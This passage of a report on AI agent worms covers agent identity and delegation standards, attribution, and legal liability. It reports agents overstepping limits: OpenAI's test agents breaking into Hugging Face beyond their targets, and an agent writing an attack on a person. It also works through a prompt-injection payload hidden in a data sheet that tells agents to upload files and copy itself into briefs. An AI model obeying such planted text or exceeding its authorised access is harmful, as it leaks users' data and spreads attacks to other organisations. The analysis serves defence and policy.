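5. The service checks Ana's signature, confirms with the identity provider that the other two tokens are valid, and makes sure that the delegation has not expired and that Ana has not withdrawn it. It then compares the request with the permission. It would hand over the invoices but refuse to change them.
6. If Ana changes her mind, she revokes the delegation, and the web address starts to report this. A service that doesn't ask again will accept the token until it expires, which is a reason to keep its life short.

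The service enforces the limit, so the limit holds even if a payload has taken over the agent. South and colleagues therefore recommend listing the exact files or functions an agent may use. A limit in plain language, such as "no private emails", depends on how the model classifies each email.

Parts of this are already in use. MCP, the standard for connecting AI applications to tools, relies on OAuth to authorise agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). But OAuth is designed for one program connecting to one service. Ana's agent may need to pass part of its authority to another agent, and that agent to a third. A proposed extension, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would require services to check the whole chain and would prevent agents from passing on more permissions than they had. In April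 2026, the survey *AI Identity* found that no production-ready standard let every service along such a chain trace it back to the person who started it.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth addresses the smaller problem of how a website can recognise a bot it has dealt with before. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has since taken up the work. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the September 2026 version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

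The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests and includes the address, and the website receiving them fetches the key and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone holding the matching private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon an address and start again under a new one.

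The signature does not have to cover the text an agent posts. At a minimum, it covers the website's name and the address of the key, and an agent has to add another field to sign the body of its message. If an infected agent posted a payload on a forum, a minimal signature would link the agent to the visit but not to the payload's text.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The working group had aimed to submit one by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog post. The post also reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, verifies the signatures. Most web requests still carry no signature. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let signers publish a card with their identity, purpose and expected request rate, but they would write these cards themselves.

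### Guidance from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working out how organisations should apply such standards to agents. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed starting with companies' own agents and leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later. That would help a company keep track of its own agents, but a worm may well arrive from an agent outside the company.

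The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles, which also cover consumers' agents, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the log of its actions. NIST accepts that existing standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It intends to demonstrate working systems and then publish a practice guide. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, describes the demonstration project as planned.

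### A poisoned document at three companies

Suppose all of this worked, and three companies used signed delegation throughout. Ana asks her agent to produce a brochure. She lets it read a folder of product files and share that access with contractors. While researching, the agent opens a data sheet from the web. A stranger has hidden instructions in it for agents to upload the product files to a certain address and to copy the instructions into every brief they write. Of the three companies' agents, only Carla's can upload files to outside addresses.

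| Company | What its agent does | What the signatures show |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's firm | Reads the data sheet and copies the paragraph into a brief for Ben's agent | Ana let her agent read the folder and share access |
| Ben's translation agency | Translates the text and copies the paragraph into a brief for Carla's agent | Ana's agent let Ben's agent read the folder |
| Carla's printing company | Opens the folder and uploads the files to the stranger's address | Ben's agent let Carla's agent read the folder |

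The service that stores the folder checks the chain each time. Every signature is valid, and all three agents have permission to read the files. After the leak, Ana can find out within minutes which agents had access and who gave it to them, which is far more than Shambaugh or Hugging Face could find out. But the chain begins with Ana, and the stranger does not appear in it because he signed nothing. An investigator with only the signatures might suspect Carla of stealing the files.

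Tighter permissions could have prevented the theft, for instance by limiting Carla's agent to approved upload addresses. They would not have stopped the paragraph from spreading, because Ana had authorised sending a brief to a contractor.

To find the stranger's part, the investigator also needs a record of where each text came from. This record would list every text that entered the agent's context in each run, with its source and time, and link each brief to the run that wrote it. She could then trace the upload back to Ben's brief, then to Ana's, and then to the data sheet, the earliest text in the chain that contains the paragraph. Booth and colleagues list tracking the origin of prompts and data as a possible area of work. Systems like CaMeL already label untrusted data, but the labels would have to travel between companies. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose can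 include the address of a log, and that log could hold this record.

Even with a complete record, the investigator would have to rerun Carla's agent without the paragraph to test whether the paragraph caused the upload. If Ben's agent had reworded the paragraph, the investigator would need the full text of both briefs, which the companies may not want to share. The web page where the trail ends could also belong to another victim.

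### Attackers who stay unidentified

Attackers have no reason to register their agents, and Meunier and Major say that their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. Services could respond by restricting agents without identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a payment service could limit how fast such agents make transactions, and that a phone company could require an identifier before connecting an agent's calls. They would require identifiers only for activities with large effects, such as big payments and contacting people, and recommended that agents without identifiers keep some access for now.

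A service that excludes unidentified agents has to tell them from people, which gets harder as software gets better at passing CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out bots. A missing signature doesn't identify a request as an agent's, because most requests have none. There are already court cases over whether a service may exclude agents that hide what they are.

These restrictions would do little to stop a worm, because the agents that spread it belong to people like Ana, who registered theirs properly. Identifiers would be more useful for cleaning up, since a service that received the payload could report which agents had sent it. Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agent traffic, which a service could close during an outbreak while people kept using the site.

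Nobody can compel a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer to give it an identifier. An automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, could make it easy for honest users of such models to get one. A dishonest user without an identifier would lose access only to services that require one. The Toronto worm doesn't request access to services, so the requirement would not affect it.

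*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without universal registration. An investigator puts a distinctive passage, called a canary, where the suspect agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its records for the passage and finds the customer. In tests on real agents, simple canaries were detectable nearly every time when nobody tried to remove them. A more robust type survives paraphrasing, and an attacker who filters it out makes his agent worse at its task. The method cannot trace an agent whose model runs on the attacker's own machine, because no company has records to search. In a worm outbreak, it would identify the customer whose agent was infected, who may not be the person who released the worm.

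### Stolen keys

A thief who has Ana's key can sign as Ana. This is a realistic worry, because stolen tokens played a part in the attacks on Nx, Cline and Hugging Face. Short signature lifetimes reduce the damage, and Web Bot Auth recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. But Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove the key from its published list, and websites may accept the key until they refresh their copies of the list. In the draft's example, those copies last a day.

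It also helps to keep credentials away from the agent. *AI Identity* describes vaults that hold the real credentials and give callers only a reference to them, so a thief who copies what the agent has gets nothing usable. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. However, a vault does not stop a confused deputy, because it would grant Ana's agent access as usual even when a payload had prompted the request.

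Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on identifiers that others can fake could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

### Privacy and gatekeepers

Identifiers can expose people who have done nothing wrong. If Ana's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, services can combine their records to work out what she reads and buys, and an attacker can learn which websites to poison to reach her. In the design by South and colleagues, the identity provider can also see which services her agent uses. Such exposure is more harmful to whistleblowers and others who depend on anonymity.

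One reply is to separate the identifier from the name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The identity provider could also give an agent a different pseudonym for each service. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that lets the agent reveal a single fact, such as that it acts for a real person.

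Each of these protections makes attribution harder. Two services that know an agent by different pseudonyms can't tell that it attacked both of them unless the provider helps. The Web Bot Auth draft advises against tying keys to individual people, so a signature may lead to a company, which then has to work out which customer was responsible. An intermediary that holds everybody's names would also attract hackers, and a government could force it to hand over the names.

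A few large companies could also end up deciding which agents may use the web. South and colleagues name Google and Facebook as examples of identity providers, and Cloudflare helped write Web Bot Auth and also checks the signatures. Web Bot Auth partly avoids this problem because any operator can publish a key at its own address without arranging it with each website. But websites can still refuse an agent whose signature is valid. If websites accepted only the names they already knew, they would shut out a new company's agents along with the attackers'.

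## Who is legally responsible for what an agent spreads?

Robert Morris wanted his worm to spread unnoticed and expose weak security. He didn't intend it to crash computers, but it did because he misjudged how often it would copy itself. A jury still convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and he appealed.

The act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had specified a mental state for both the access and the damage. Congress removed the one for damage in 1986, so the court concluded that only the access had to be intentional.

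Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at three universities and was allowed to send mail to other computers on the network. The court replied that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into computers where he had no account, instead of using the program to send mail. It left in place his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

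The ruling fits someone who writes an agent worm well. Anyone may email Ana, but the worm's author does it to get at files he has no right to see, and he is not excused because the worm spread further than he expected. Congress has since rewritten the damage offence. One form now covers knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causing damage that way, which could cover sending a payload even if its author never logs in anywhere. Another form keeps the rule from Morris's case.

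Ana, whose infected agent passes the payload on, did not intend any unauthorised access. The court cited a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Switching off her agent's approval requests might be careless, but it would not make the access intentional. Her position would be weaker if she left the agent running after somebody told her about the infection.

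### Whose access is it?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* raises the question of who "accesses" a website when an agent uses it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Browsers normally send websites a short label that identifies them, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the assistant. Amazon alleges that the assistant posed as Google Chrome and that Perplexity ignored at least five warnings, according to Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*.

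A district judge barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case in which a company was held liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who gains access, and the assistant is a tool. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

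The judges limited their decision to the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence, and whether a company with more control over an agent could be the one gaining access. They also noted that Amazon could still set rules through its terms of service.

The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the new complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims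 Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

Ana's case differs from the one in the August ruling, which seems to count against her because it treats an agent's access as its user's. Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to shop, whereas Ana never asked for what the payload made her agent do. The payload's author is more like those customers, because he is the one using the agent as a tool.

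The ruling leaves a gap when no person authored the attack. OpenAI told its agents to break into test targets, and they also broke into Hugging Face. If an agent is only a tool, its plan can't count as the intent the law requires, and a court might find that no person intended the access.

### Claims against everyone else

Suppose a stranger emails a payload to an agent that Ben uses at his translation agency. The agent passes it to Carla's agent, which deletes her family photographs and $100,000 worth of work. Carla could consider claims against five parties. For each party, the table gives the strongest claim under three kinds of law and the likely defence.

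| Party | Computer misuse | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the payload | He sent it to cause damage. He may say he was only testing, or that somebody else wrote it. | He could foresee the harm. He may deny that his text caused it. | He sells no product. |
| Ben, the user | He knew of the infection and let it continue. Otherwise he lacked intent. | He ignored a warning. He may say the text was invisible. | He supplies no product. |
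| The agency, which deployed the agent | Same as for Ben. | It let the agent send mail unchecked. It may blame the stranger's crime. | It has a case to answer only if it supplies the agent to others. |
| The model's developer | Its servers direct the agent. It can cite the Perplexity ruling. | It knew that its models obey some injections. It may say it took reasonable care and the agency chose the permissions. | The model was unsafe for reading strangers' mail. It may say no model resists every attack. |
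| The mail service | It kept delivering a known payload. It may say it only carried a message. | It ignored reports of the worm. US law generally protects services from liability for what users send. | It may say it provides a service and not a product. |

Carla's best negligence claim is probably against the agency. Californian law makes people responsible for harm they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property (California Legislature, 2025), and other American states have similar rules. The agency decided which actions its agent could take without approval. It is also usually liable for Ben's carelessness at work, so Carla has little reason to sue him. The agency can reply that it used the default settings and that a criminal caused the harm. This defence gets weaker as warnings about prompt injection become better known, because courts are less willing to excuse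 a defendant who should have expected the crime.

Carla also has to prove that the payload from Ben's agent caused the deletion, which in a civil court means showing that it more likely than not did. Rerunning her agent could give a probability. A figure like the 83 per cent in the earlier deleted-folder example might be enough, though some judges are reluctant to rely on a percentage alone. The same figure would probably not be enough for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

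If Dev's agent had also sent Carla the same payload, each sender could argue that the other's message would have caused the harm anyway, and she might lose against both. Many courts avoid that result by treating both messages as causes if either alone would have been enough.

### "The AI did it by itself"

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was introduced as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else shares the fault.

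The law firm Baker Botts describes the law as narrow but targeted. The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so Carla would still have to show that the agency was careless.

AB 316 would make little difference to her case, because the agency can truthfully say that a stranger's payload was involved and doesn't need to claim that its agent acted alone. The law matters more when nobody attacked the agent. If a California court heard a case like that of the agent MJ Rathbun, the operator could not escape liability by saying that the agent wrote its attack on Shambaugh by itself, but he could still argue that he had taken reasonable care.

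### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of its rules would help Carla if she lived in the EU:

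- A court deciding whether an agent is defective has to consider cybersecurity.
- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.
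- A model can count as a component of the agent, so its developer may be liable along with the company that sells the agent.

The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, although EU countries may limit this defence. This defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which researchers have been describing for years. A better argument is that the agent was not defective, because people can't reasonably expect it to resist every attack.

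The directive covers only some kinds of harm. Carla could claim for the photographs but not for the destroyed work, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't compensate businesses, and a breach of privacy alone isn't grounds for a claim. Many victims of a worm like Morris II, which leaked contacts from email assistants, would therefore get nothing under the directive. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may not cover some personal agents.

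### Official inquiries in 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so when they failed to protect customers' data. On 30 September, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on the FTC's inquiry into AI companies. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requires the company to hand over records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

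According to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath and later send demands to other AI companies. These are demands for evidence, and the FTC would have to show separately that a company broke the law.

In September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests lead to hacks. That would make it much easier to hold OpenAI liable in the Hugging Face case, because the victim would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it. But it would not cover a worm that a stranger releases among customers' agents.

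Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Australian government's investigation of the Medicare breach covers both OpenAI's actions and the government's own failure to notice the agent. Victims' conduct matters in private lawsuits too, because a court can reduce their compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the loss.

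### When nobody finds the author

If the author is never found, somebody else has to bear the loss. One proposal is to make deployers pay, because they choose an agent's permissions and can limit what it sends. Carla would have little to trace for such a claim, because the message came from the agency's account.

How much she gets depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose a jury finds the stranger 80 per cent responsible for her lost work and the agency 20 per cent. If each defendant owes only its own share, she gets $20,000 of her $100,000 from the agency. Under California's rule for economic losses, the agency could owe her the full amount and would have to find the stranger to recover the other $80,000.

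Making developers pay has other advantages, because a developer can make a model more resistant for all its customers at once and usually has more money than a translation agency. But Carla would have to find out which model Ben's agent was using, and her own agent's model may have been the one at fault. The developer could also fairly object that it did not decide to let the agent send mail without approval. If the model was open-weight, the developer may have had no contact with the agency.

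Under strict liability, Carla would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Applied to companies that sell agents, the rule works reasonably well even when the attacker can't be found, because the seller has to pay either way. It could also discourage small companies from selling useful agents, because even a careful company might have to pay for an attack it could not have stopped.

Strict liability for everyone who runs an agent would work badly in a worm outbreak. Carla would recover her loss from the agency, which would recover it from whoever ran the agent that infected its own, and so on up the chain. The first victim would end up paying, though they may have been no more careless than the others. If one of the infections could not be traced, the loss would fall on the last person the claims could reach.

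Insurance can pay Carla without anyone identifying the author or deciding who was at fault. Insurers can also charge customers less if they keep logs and use sandboxes. But an insurer relies on its customers not all having losses at the same time. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim each year. It can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. A worm that strikes once in 30 years and hits 30 per cent of customers also causes an average of 100 claims a year, but all 3,000 arrive together. The insurer would need large reserves, or a government willing to cover the worst years.

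Attribution can matter even here, because many cyber insurance policies exclude attacks backed by a state. The insurer normally has to prove that such an exclusion applies, so Carla may be more likely to get paid if nobody finds out who wrote the worm.
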